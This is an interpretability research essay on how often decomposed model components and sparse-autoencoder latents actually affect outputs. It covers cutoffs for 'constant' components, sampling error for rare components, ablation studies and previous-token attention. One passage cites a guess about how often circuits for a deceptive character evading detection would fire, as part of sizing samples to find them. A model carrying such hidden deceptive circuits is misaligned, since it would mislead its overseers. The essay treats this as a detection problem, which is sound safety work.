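No agreed cutoff separates constant components from occasional ones. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the subcomponents at 96.7% and 99.8% as nearly constantly active, and the one at 16% as frequent but not constant, but they state no general rule. Any cutoff between 16% and 96.7% would fit these descriptions, so we can't tell from them how to classify a component at 50% or 80%. In places they also call the query subcomponent at 96.7% "always active", which is loose, since it is unimportant on about 17 tokens in every 512.

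A cutoff very close to 100% would exclude some components however much the model uses them. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query is, and no query subcomponent can matter at that position. In sequences of 512 tokens, the highest importance frequency a query subcomponent can reach is therefore 511/512, or 99.8%. A 99.9% cutoff would never classify one as constant.

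Research on sparse autoencoders also uses cutoffs, but for activation density rather than importance. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In part of their analysis, they select pairs of latents in which at least one exceeds 20%, and they describe a geometric pattern that is clearest above 30%.

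The choice among these cutoffs changes what counts as dense. Sun and colleagues' examples include seven dense latents that promote or suppress words starting with a particular letter, with densities from 11% to 16%. A cutoff of 20% would exclude all seven. Applying the 10% cutoff to importance frequencies would put the key subcomponent at 16% in the same class as the one at 99.8%.

Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which is another reason not to apply a cutoff for latents to rank-one subcomponents. They score each latent by looking for a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors are both nearly opposite to its own, with 1 as a perfect match. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9.

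A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along one line. Suppose the model's activations lie on the positive side of a line on 60% of tokens and on the negative side on 40%. The two latents would have densities of at most 60% and 40%, even if the model used the line on every token. A rank-one subcomponent reads positive and negative values with the same vector, so it could have an importance frequency of 100%. A 95% cutoff for "constant" would then include the subcomponent but exclude both latents.

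Combining both signs in one subcomponent can also hide two separate roles. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to do one thing when their input was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. If each role mattered on a different 8% of tokens, the subcomponent would have a frequency of 16%, twice the frequency of either role.

Grouping subcomponents raises the same issue, because a group counts as important at a token if any of its members is. Two subcomponents that each matter on 10% of tokens form a group with a frequency of 10% if they always matter together and 20% if they never do. A large enough group of occasional subcomponents could count as constant by any definition.

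Giving the percentage is more informative than calling a component constant. Near 100%, the number of exceptions is easier to interpret than the percentage. A component at 96.7% has about 16 times as many exceptions as one at 99.8%, and calling both "nearly constant" hides that difference.

### How many tokens are enough

Sampling error is easy to make small for a component that matters often. A frequency $F$ estimated from $n$ independent tokens has a standard error of $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$. With a million such tokens, an estimate of 16% has a 95% interval of about ±0.07 percentage points.

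Rare components are harder to measure because the sample may not contain them at all. The chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once in $n$ independent tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a one-in-a-million event, $n$ is about 3 million. The same calculation gives the rule of three, which says that if an event never occurs in $n$ independent tokens, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about $3/n$. A component that never matters in a sample of a million tokens could therefore still have a frequency of about three in a million. Under VPD's rule, a subcomponent that scored 1 at that rate would still count as alive.

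One step of VPD's training covers 32,768 tokens, so an event that occurs once per million tokens appears about once every 30 steps. Over 400,000 steps it occurs about 13,000 times, which gives the decomposition many chances to learn a subcomponent for it. A batch of 128 sequences, the size used for the adversarial tests, would have a 94% chance of not containing it.

The components that matter most for safety may be less rare than this. A commenter on the forum post announcing Bushnaq and colleagues' work guessed that circuits for something like a deceptive character trying not to get caught would be useful on about one token in 10,000 of pretraining text, not one in 10 million. If so, 30,000 independent tokens would probably be enough to see such a circuit at least once. Working out what a component does takes more examples. The labelling procedure uses up to 30 per subcomponent, and collecting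 30 takes about 300,000 tokens if the subcomponent fires on one token in 10,000, or 30 million if it fires on one in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because the rest fired too rarely for reliable labels.

All of this arithmetic assumes independent tokens, and tokens from the same document are not independent. A component that responds to mathematical notation may matter hundreds of times in one paper and never in a novel. If a sample consists of sequences of $m$ tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tokens of the same sequence (in whether the component matters there), $N$ tokens contain about as much information as

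$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. To illustrate, let the sequences have 512 tokens and the correlation be 0.05, a value chosen only for the example. The denominator is 26.55, so a million tokens are worth about 38,000 independent ones. The interval around 16% grows from 0.07 to about 0.4 percentage points on either side, which still hardly matters. If the same correlation held for a component that never appeared in the sample, the upper limit on its frequency would rise from three in a million to about 80 in a million.

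For a rare component the correlation could easily be much higher. For example, a hypothetical component might matter on 50 tokens in one of every 10,000 documents, and nowhere else. If each document has 512 tokens, the component's importance frequency is about ten in a million, and the formula for independent tokens gives 300,000 tokens as enough to find it. But the sample has to include one of the documents where the component matters, and a 95% chance of that takes about 30,000 documents, or 15 million tokens. Many short excerpts from different documents are therefore better than a few long ones with the same total number of tokens.

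A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the scores. If the network that predicts importances wrongly gave a positive score on one token in 10,000, a component that mattered on one in a million would have 100 false counts for every true one. Its measured frequency would be about 100 times too high, and the confidence interval around it could still be narrow. An experimenter can check for false positives by ablating the component on a sample of the tokens with positive scores. The same error rate would matter much less for a frequency near 100%, changing it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

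### What to report with the percentage

To interpret an importance frequency, a reader needs the threshold, the source of the text, the number of tokens and an interval that allows for clustering. The experimenter can get the standard error for this interval without estimating the correlation, by calculating the frequency separately in each document and dividing the standard deviation across documents by the square root of the number of documents. This works when documents have equal length; otherwise the longer ones need more weight. For very rare components, where most documents contribute a zero, it is safer to state how many documents contained the component.

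An entry for a subcomponent, with invented numbers, might read: "Importance is above 0.1 on 16.0% of tokens (95% interval 15.6% to 16.4%), above 0 on 19%, and above 0.5 on 14%, measured on a million tokens in 1,953 sequences of held-out text from the Pile." The frequencies at the other thresholds take up only one line and would reveal a component whose scores cluster just above 0.1. A histogram of all the scores would be better, with a logarithmic scale to keep very small scores visible.

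It also helps to break the counts down by position and by token, because different patterns can produce the same overall frequency. A component would have an importance frequency of 99.8% if it were unimportant only at one fixed position in every 512-token sequence, or if it were unimportant only on semicolons and semicolons made up 0.2% of the tokens.

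## Active features that do not change the output

A component can be active on many tokens where removing it does not change the output, so activation density is not a reliable substitute for importance frequency. Density takes much less compute to measure, because a single run over a text gives every component's activation at every token, whereas measuring importance requires ablations or a trained predictor.

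One reason an active feature may not change the output is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a subcomponent that reads one feature also picks up a little of others. Suppose a subcomponent reads along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature lies along $(0.1, 0.995)$. When that feature has strength 3, the subcomponent reads 0.3. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 ($1/\sqrt{768}$), so subcomponents pick up some incidental activation at almost every token. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect more subcomponents to interact with the activations than to matter for the output.

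These small signals may not affect later layers. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 outputs zero whether its input is 0 or 0.3. Deleting a component that writes a strong signal can also leave the output unchanged if a later layer subtracts whatever the component wrote, because the deletion removes the subtraction too. In the earlier example of the cancelling pair A and B, by contrast, B kept subtracting 3 after A was deleted.

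### A query without a matching key

Attention is another reason an active feature may not change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of 1.attn.q:308, a query subcomponent in layer 1 of their 67-million-parameter model. It is strongly active on most copula verbs, which link a subject to a description, including forms of "to be" and verbs such as "seems" and "remain". But it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it was announced that". In "Senator Ensign was living at", it is highly active but unimportant. It is also usually unimportant after personal pronouns such as "she" and "they".

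A query subcomponent affects the output mainly by changing where the model attends, which also depends on the keys at earlier tokens. In one attention head, a query subcomponent at token $t$ and a key subcomponent at an earlier token $t'$ together add

$$s_{t,t'} = \big(\vec{V}_Q\cdot x_t\big)\,\big(\vec{U}_Q^{\top} R_{t-t'}\,\vec{U}_K\big)\,\big(\vec{V}_K\cdot x_{t'}\big)$$

to the dot product that determines attention. The first factor is what the query subcomponent reads at the verb, and the last is what the key subcomponent reads at the earlier word. The middle factor measures how well the vectors they write match. The rotation $R$ makes this match depend on the distance between the two tokens.

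If either reading is close to zero, the product is too. For example, suppose the verb is the 20th token, the match factor is 0.5, and nothing else contributes to the dot products.

| Earlier word | Query reads at the verb | Key reads at the earlier word | Added to the dot product | Attention weight on the earlier word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it" | 4 | 3 | 6 | 95.5% |
| "she" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.0% |

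Without the query subcomponent, each of the 20 tokens would have a weight of 5%. Removing the subcomponent therefore lowers the weight on "it" by about 90 percentage points, but the weight on "she" by only 1 point. The query subcomponent's activation is the same in both cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues found two attention-key subcomponents that match this query. One is active on "it", and the other is most active on "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". Both interact with the query most strongly in head 3 and more weakly in head 5. The key for "there" can also be active without being important, because it tends to be important when a copula verb follows. The network that predicts importance can account for that verb because its input includes later tokens.

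If copula verbs made up 3% of a text and a matching word preceded a quarter of them, the query would be strongly active on 3% of tokens but important on only 0.75%. How often it is important probably also depends on how much text comes before the verb. Bushnaq and colleagues call the mechanism overzealous because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query could therefore be unimportant in a sentence at the start of a document but important if the same sentence appeared a paragraph later.

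This explanation is based on comparing examples and calculating the products above. A more direct test would be to delete both key subcomponents and check whether removing the query still changes predictions after "it is" and "there is".

### Ablating latents that respond to one word

In 2024, Gao and colleagues used ablation to evaluate whole autoencoders. They introduced ablation sparsity, which measures whether deleting a latent changes a few logits or many. It generally improved as they added latents to the autoencoder. It also improved as they allowed more latents to be active per token, until the number of active latents approached the dimension of the residual stream.

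Ablation sparsity measures how few logits change when a latent is ablated, whereas importance frequency measures how often the latent affects the output across a text. A latent could change a single logit at every token, or thousands of logits at one token in a million. Later studies have looked more closely at how much the output depends on individual latents.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested latents that each respond to one word and its variants. They used autoencoders from three families on six models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the ablations, they selected latents whose decoder vector pointed towards one token's embedding much more than towards any other. They ran each model on 4,096 128-token sequences of web text, set a latent to zero wherever it was active, and measured the change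 in the logit of that latent's token. As a control, they ablated another latent with a similar average activation from the same autoencoder.

Deleting the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. However, most individual effects were small, as this table of the five most common types of word shows.

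| Type of word | Latents | Average change in logit | Share with a change above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

Every latent in the table was active at five or more positions, but only about 15% changed the logit by more than 0.1. This share varies between autoencoders, and was 69.7% in a separate check of 2,872 latents from the LlamaScope family.

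Redundancy may explain some of the small effects. After deleting each latent, Cho and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream of the same layer to see how highly the latent's token still ranked. The token's rank stayed within twice its original value (or within a small minimum) for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope latents, compared with 62% to 71% of GemmaScope latents on the two Gemma-2 models. They conclude that other latents compensate for the deleted one in LlamaScope, though the same result could occur if the deleted latent had contributed little.

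A small change in this logit doesn't show that the model doesn't use the latent. For a latent that responds to "Manhattan", the test measures whether deleting it at "Manhattan" makes a second "Manhattan" less likely to follow. The test would miss a large drop in the probability of "Project", which KL divergence would detect.

The logit is also a poor measure of the effect of deleting features in early layers. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, deleting features changed the logit by an average of −0.020 in the first quarter of layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. But deletions in early layers caused more total disruption in the layers after them than deletions in late layers did, partly because more layers follow them.

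Cho and colleagues averaged each latent's effect over the positions where it was active, so their results don't give an importance frequency. But under zero ablation, a latent's importance frequency can't exceed its activation density, because zeroing an inactive latent has no effect. In GPT-2 small, the latent for "triangle" is active on 0.009% of tokens, so its importance frequency is at most 0.009%.

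*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares selected sets of latents with matched sets that were active about as often and as strongly. Deleting the selected sets at the final token of a prompt lowered task accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. In each combination, accuracy fell more than it did on average when matched sets were deleted. Latents with similar activation densities can therefore differ greatly in how much they matter for a task.

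*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures how zero-ablating a latent affects predictions over the whole vocabulary. It tests 100 latents per sampled layer, chosen because their decoder vectors favour a coherent group of tokens. Depending on the layer and model, the median KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.38 for these latents and 0.0001 to 0.005 for neighbours of similar norm on the same prompts. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore classify the median selected latent as important, but not the median neighbour. Repeating the measurement at every token of a large text would give an importance frequency.

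### Latents that are silent where the model answers

A latent that is inactive at the token where the model gives its answer may still affect that answer, because attention can carry forward what the latent wrote at an earlier token. A researcher who looks only at activations on the answer token can miss this effect.

Active features often left the output unchanged in the experiments reported in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, which used four models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or completing a subtraction. Researchers often choose features by how closely their activations track the model's answers. The experiments compared this approach with gradient estimates and actual ablations on 1,755 held-out prompts.

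One test used a linear probe to predict the effect of an ablation from a latent's activation at the final token. In GPT-2 and two Gemma-2 models, the probe predicted almost no effect for 29% to 37% of the selected latents, even though the gradient estimate was not negligible. Almost all of these latents were never active at the final token. The probe and the gradient estimate differed in this way for only 4% of the selected latents in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model had just 23 cases.

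Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

A strong activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the latent ranked first by one activation-based method barely changes that probability. Deleting the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this changes the model's activations only a quarter as much as deleting the first. This example was chosen after the main results were known, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

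The paper's formulas also show how the choice between zero and mean ablation affects rare latents. Let $z$ be a latent's activation on a prompt and $\Gamma$ the rate at which the output rises with it. For a latent at a single position, the estimated average effect of zero ablation is

$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \text{cov}(z,\Gamma).$$

Mean ablation removes the first term and leaves only the covariance. The table compares two invented latents.

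| Invented latent | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation 5 on every prompt, $\Gamma = 0.01$ | −0.05 | 0 |
| Activation 10 on 1% of prompts, where $\Gamma = 0.5$; both 0 elsewhere | −0.05 | −0.0495 |

The rare latent keeps almost all of its effect under mean ablation because it is active on exactly the prompts where the model depends on it. In the real experiments, the covariance was larger than the other term for a substantial share of the selected latents.

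These results show that activation poorly predicts the effect of an ablation, but they don't give the share of tokens on which a latent matters. Each ablation removed a latent at every token except the first, so a latent with a large effect could have mattered at one token or at several. The main analyses also averaged effects over groups of at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length.

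### Wider autoencoders

Adding latents to an autoencoder increases the number that are active at least occasionally. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested whether the number that affect the output grows at the same rate. They compared seven autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with similar L0 and 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents.

The number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. Sarkar and Deka counted a latent as affecting the output if its average attribution patching score exceeded a threshold. The number of these latents grew only 4.35-fold (95% interval 3.86 to 4.91), from 328 to 1,427.

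Sarkar and Deka set the threshold to select the top 2% of latents in the smallest autoencoder, which gave a starting count of 328. The count rose unevenly as the autoencoders grew: 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. From its low of 171, it rose 8.3-fold while the autoencoder grew 16-fold. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the dip occurred because some directions split across several latents that each fell below the threshold, but they hadn't saved the data to test this directly.

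The growth rate also depends on the threshold. At one tenth of the original threshold, the count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of active latents grew. At 0.3 times, it grew 12.3-fold. Sarkar and Deka report that this failed the robustness test they had set in advance, although growth stayed between 3.1-fold and 4.4-fold at the original threshold and above. An appendix gives growth of 4.0-fold to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3 times.

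L0 affects the count even more. In another set of autoencoders, where L0 was not held constant, the count reached 28,801 at the largest size, about 88 times the starting figure. Sarkar and Deka attribute the increase to more latents being active per token, so they rely on the set with matched L0.

It is also unclear how well the scores identify latents whose deletion would change the output. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the last was not clearly different from zero.

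The count also doesn't show how many prompts a latent affects. A latent could pass the threshold of about 0.0000036 by scoring 0.001 on one of the 200 prompts or 0.000005 on all of them.

The sample may also explain part of the gap between the two growth rates. Sarkar and Deka computed the scores only for the last token of each prompt. The count of 249,566 active latents must come from many more tokens, because 200 last tokens would need more than 1,200 active latents each, on average, to reach it. A latent active on one token in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of being active at any of those 200 tokens. When L0 stays the same, average density falls as the autoencoder grows, so larger autoencoders have more latents that a sample this small could easily miss.

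### Low average effect, large effect on a few tokens

Low activation density is not a reliable sign that a latent is unimportant. Sarkar and Deka compared activation density with whether a latent passed the threshold in 20 autoencoders of four designs. In three designs, rarely active latents were more likely to pass, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.10. In the fourth, TopK, the correlation was +0.74, which they attribute to the TopK rule linking how often a latent is active to its average strength.

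Selecting latents by average effect can also exclude rare ones that matter a great deal. Sarkar and Deka found an example in 56 Pythia-70M latents that Marks and colleagues had identified as important for subject-verb agreement. On prompts designed to test agreement, 55 of the 56 were among the top 5% of latents by average score. On general text from the Pile, only about two were (4%). Few tokens in general text require the model to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so even a latent that decides this choice has a very small average effect.

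## Components that matter on almost every token

Unlike these rare latents, two subcomponents in layer 1 of the 67-million-parameter model matter on almost every token. The query subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329 on 99.8%, assuming Bushnaq and colleagues list the percentages in the same order as the names. Together, the two subcomponents make the model attend to the tokens just before the current one.

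### Attention to recent tokens

Many language models have a previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token before the current one. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token on average. Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for subcomponents that might produce this behaviour in many heads at once.

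Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weight norms in their matrices and are also the most frequently important. Their norms are largest in head 1 but substantial in other heads too. This spread across heads is weak evidence by itself, because every query and key subcomponent in the layer has some weight in more than one head.

They then calculated how strongly each pair of query and key subcomponents interacts at each distance. To describe the weights alone, they took the earlier formula for a pair's contribution to the dot product and replaced the two readings with the lengths of the reading vectors and the signs that the readings usually have:

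$$S(\tau) = \sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|\vec{V}_Q\|\,\|\vec{V}_K\|\;\vec{U}_Q^{\top} R_\tau\,\vec{U}_K.$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance in tokens, and each $\sigma$ is the sign of the subcomponent's average activation on the tokens where it is important. For query 316 and key 329, $S$ is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and in other heads.

The distance enters through the rotation $R_\tau$. The model splits each head's 128 dimensions into 64 planes and rotates the vectors in each plane by an angle proportional to the distance. If a plane turns by 0.5 radians per token, and two vectors of length 1 line up in it at a distance of one token, their match is $\cos(0.5(\tau-1))$. This is 1 at one token, 0.88 at two, 0.07 at four and −0.99 at seven. The match in that plane returns to about 1 at 13 or 14 tokens, but the other planes turn at different speeds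 and are out of step by then, so the sum over all planes can stay highest at short distances.

Neither subcomponent therefore needs information about position. If the values read by the query and the key were each constant across tokens, the pair would still favour recent tokens, because only the distance would vary.

Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance over a set of prompts. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

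The test behind the second result averages over all tokens, so it could miss subcomponents that matter on only a few. In the earlier example of "it is" and "there is", one query subcomponent moved about 90 percentage points of attention, but on only 0.75% of tokens. Removing it would change the average by about 0.7 points, which would be hard to see on a plot. The ablation therefore shows only that no other single query subcomponent is needed for recent-token attention on average.

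Removing query 316 also removes its interactions with every key, so Bushnaq and colleagues needed another test to establish the role of key 329. On individual prompts, they subtracted only the contribution of query 316 paired with key 329 from the dot products and recalculated the attention. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

Both intervention experiments measured changes in attention weights, not predictions. They are good evidence that the pair directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. The claim that predictions depend on the two subcomponents at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens is based on the learned importance scores, not on deleting either subcomponent at each token.

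### What the heads copy

Heads that attend to the same recent tokens might copy the same information or different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces of the residual stream that the heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. Scores range from 0 for subspaces with nothing in common to 1 for identical subspaces. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 before the weighting.

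The heads' reading subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their writing subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak and suggest that the heads mostly copy different information, which would explain why the model uses several heads for one attention pattern. This evidence is observational because the comparison did not involve ablating the information each head carries.

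Layer 3 has a clearer example of constant attention that moves selective content. The route described earlier, which carries information that a princess is female to the token "lost", uses query and key subcomponents that are important on almost every token. The value subcomponent they work with gets its largest single contribution from an earlier subcomponent that responds to female names and other words associated with women, among other things. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponent at the end of this route, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

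The attention here seems to be the model's general previous-token attention, with only the value depending on gender. In the same experiment, the six subcomponents that suffice to predict "his" after "The prince lost" also predicted "his" when the prompt contained "princess". Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the male pronoun is a default that the model overrides when it detects a female word. But the six subcomponents are not robust to adversarial masks, so other parts of the network may well contribute to the default.

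### A constant query and an occasional key

Query 316 also interacts with 1.attn.k:119, the key subcomponent that is important on 16% of tokens.

| | Key 329 | Key 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance frequency | 99.8% | 16% |
| Where it is important | Almost everywhere | Punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words, such as "the" and "and" |
| Distance at which it interacts most with query 316 | Short | Longer |
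| Information it helps to move | All kinds | Mostly punctuation and syntax |
| Evidence for its role with query 316 | Weights, attention scores and interventions on attention | Weights and attention scores |

As in the earlier example of "it is", the query has an effect through this key only where the key is active. The computation is conditional because the query is active on every token, but the key is active only at boundaries.

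In the prompts that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, the pair contributed substantially to most heads' attention to earlier boundary tokens (full stops, commas and newlines), but the range differed by head. Head 4 attended to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 to those a few tokens back, and head 2 only mildly to very recent ones. Head 1 seemed to increase boundary tokens' attention to themselves. Head 4 is the only head in the layer that seems not to contribute to attention to the previous token.

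Key 119 tends to be important together with 17 particular value subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues list automatically generated labels for these, including opening brackets and quotes, closing delimiters, commas and semicolons, and newlines and indentation. The key thus picks out boundaries in general, and the values specify the kind of boundary. This information would help the model close a bracket, continue a bulleted list or keep track of whether it is inside a quotation. Bushnaq and colleagues infer these uses from the content of the values without tracing what later layers do with them.

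This behaviour could easily be several times as frequent as its key, and neither 96.7% nor 16% measures how often it occurs. The importance of key 119 is counted at the boundary token, but the attention comes from later tokens, and many of them can attend to the same comma. If boundaries fell independently on 16% of tokens and a head could attend to the previous two tokens, 29% of positions would have a boundary within reach ($1-0.84^2$). The share would be 83% with a reach of ten tokens and 97% with a reach of 20. Real boundaries cluster in code and are further apart in long sentences, so the true shares will differ.

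For "it is" and "there is", the behaviour occurred less often than its query was active, because most verbs had no matching word before them. One could measure how often a behaviour matters by subtracting the pair's contribution at one query position at a time and counting the positions where the predictions change by more than a threshold.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the vast majority of attention scores in layer 1 seem to involve at least one of the constant subcomponents. Many behaviours that occur only occasionally therefore depend on these subcomponents, and removing query 316 would disrupt attention to both syntax boundaries and recent tokens.

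### Are dense latents real?

Although their training favours sparsity, sparse autoencoders also learn latents that are active on a large share of tokens, often between 10% and 50%. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and researchers have suspected that some or all of them are artefacts of training. Sun and colleagues argue that they usually represent signals the language model itself carries on many tokens.

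Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, set the activations in that subspace to zero, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, though it should have learned some if the training procedure produced them whatever the data. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not make dense latents less common.

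This shows that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but not that the model uses those directions. The control may also have removed less variance from the activations than the main experiment did, since dense latents are active so often. Removing non-dense directions with the same total variance would be a stricter control.

The geometry supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues found the pairs of opposite latents, described earlier, in both GPT-2 and Gemma and in two types of autoencoder. Random training failures would be unlikely to produce such regular pairs.

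Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense latents represent and found six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Context binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model's prediction is | Ablation changes the uncertainty |
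| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Prediction score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Interventions on the model support only context binding and entropy. The evidence for the others comes from correlations or the latents' weights, so those latents could be active on many tokens without changing many predictions.

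There is nevertheless convincing evidence that the position latents represent position. Sun and colleagues tested them on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents that follow the distance from the start of a paragraph did not respond to newlines that the experimenters had inserted for formatting, so these latents seem to track real paragraph breaks. It makes sense for the model to carry such information at every token, since a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

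The entropy latents are the best candidates for components that matter on almost every token. They read from directions that have almost no effect in the final scoring step. Only 0.4% of the latents in the last layer align with these directions, but three quarters of those are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in that layer.

A signal that the scoring step ignores can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before that step. Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3 and a perpendicular, ignored part has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the first part has length 0.6. If the ignored part disappears, the first part has length 1 after rescaling. All logit differences grow by two thirds, so a difference of 2 becomes 3.33. In a choice between two tokens, this raises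 the probability of the favoured one from 88% to 97%.

When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of such latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed, which supports this explanation. Some other latents in the same class had almost no effect on uncertainty, so the class may have several functions.

The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. In one text, the two latents of a pair seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, while in another they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which topic the resulting text matched. For 11 pairs in the middle layers, the second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the output with passages from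 the same text, and 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts.

This suggests that such a latent works like a storage slot whose contents change from text to text. It would then be active often because the model always has a current topic, and no single description of a topic would fit all its activations. Sun and colleagues concede that the latents could also represent general properties that are hard to describe.

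### What suppressing dense latents would test

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment can't distinguish these mixtures from real dense features, because removing the directions would eliminate both.

They present their results as a challenge to recent work that adds penalties to the training loss to eliminate dense latents. But the retraining experiment doesn't measure the harm such a penalty does, because it removes the signal from the activations before training. A penalty leaves the signal there and discourages the autoencoder from representing it with a dedicated latent.

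The signal might then end up in the reconstruction error, or the autoencoder might spread it over many sparse latents. For example, a signal present on 60% of tokens could be split among 100 latents that are each active on a different 0.6%. Each latent would look sparse, although the language model would use the signal as before.

A penalty could also have benefits. The last layer of Gemma 2 2B has 21 dense latents for initial letters. These make up 20% of its dense latents, so it has about 105 in total. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active at each token. Without them, the autoencoder could represent other features instead. A fair test would compare autoencoders trained with and without the penalty at the same L0, measuring how much the language model's loss increases when their reconstructions are inserted. It would also need to check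 whether the sparse latents that replace the dense ones are easier to interpret.

### Explaining a frequency near 100%

A very high importance frequency could have several explanations, for both latents and rank-one subcomponents. Each explanation predicts a different result from further tests.

| Explanation | Test result that would support it |
|---|---|
| General machinery that responds to the input | Removal changes most predictions, and so does holding the component at its average |
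| A fixed offset | Removal changes most predictions, but holding the component at its average does not |
| Several mechanisms merged into one | The component splits into parts that the model needs on different tokens |
| A threshold set too low | A slightly higher threshold greatly reduces the frequency |
| Damage from uneven removal | Removal at one token changes predictions, but removal at all tokens does not |

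Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 could be both general machinery and a fixed offset. If the value each one reads is nearly the same at every token, constant vectors added to every query and every key could replace them. The pair would then be a fixed preference for recent tokens, but the model would still need it for most of its predictions. To test this, one could hold both values at their averages and check whether attention and predictions stay the same. If they changed, the model would be using the variation in those values.

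Removing a subcomponent at only some tokens can be especially misleading for keys. Suppose a key subcomponent adds 3 to the dot product of each of 20 tokens, whatever their distance, and their scores are otherwise equal. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so each token receives 5% of the attention with or without the subcomponent. But removing it at only one token lowers that token's share from 5% to 0.26%. VPD draws its masks separately at each position, so it could score this subcomponent as important on every token even though deleting it everywhere would change nothing.

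This can't be the whole explanation for key 329. Subtracting its interaction with query 316 at all positions destroyed attention to recent tokens, so the pair's effect depends on distance. Other constant key subcomponents would need the same check before anyone concluded that the model relies on them.

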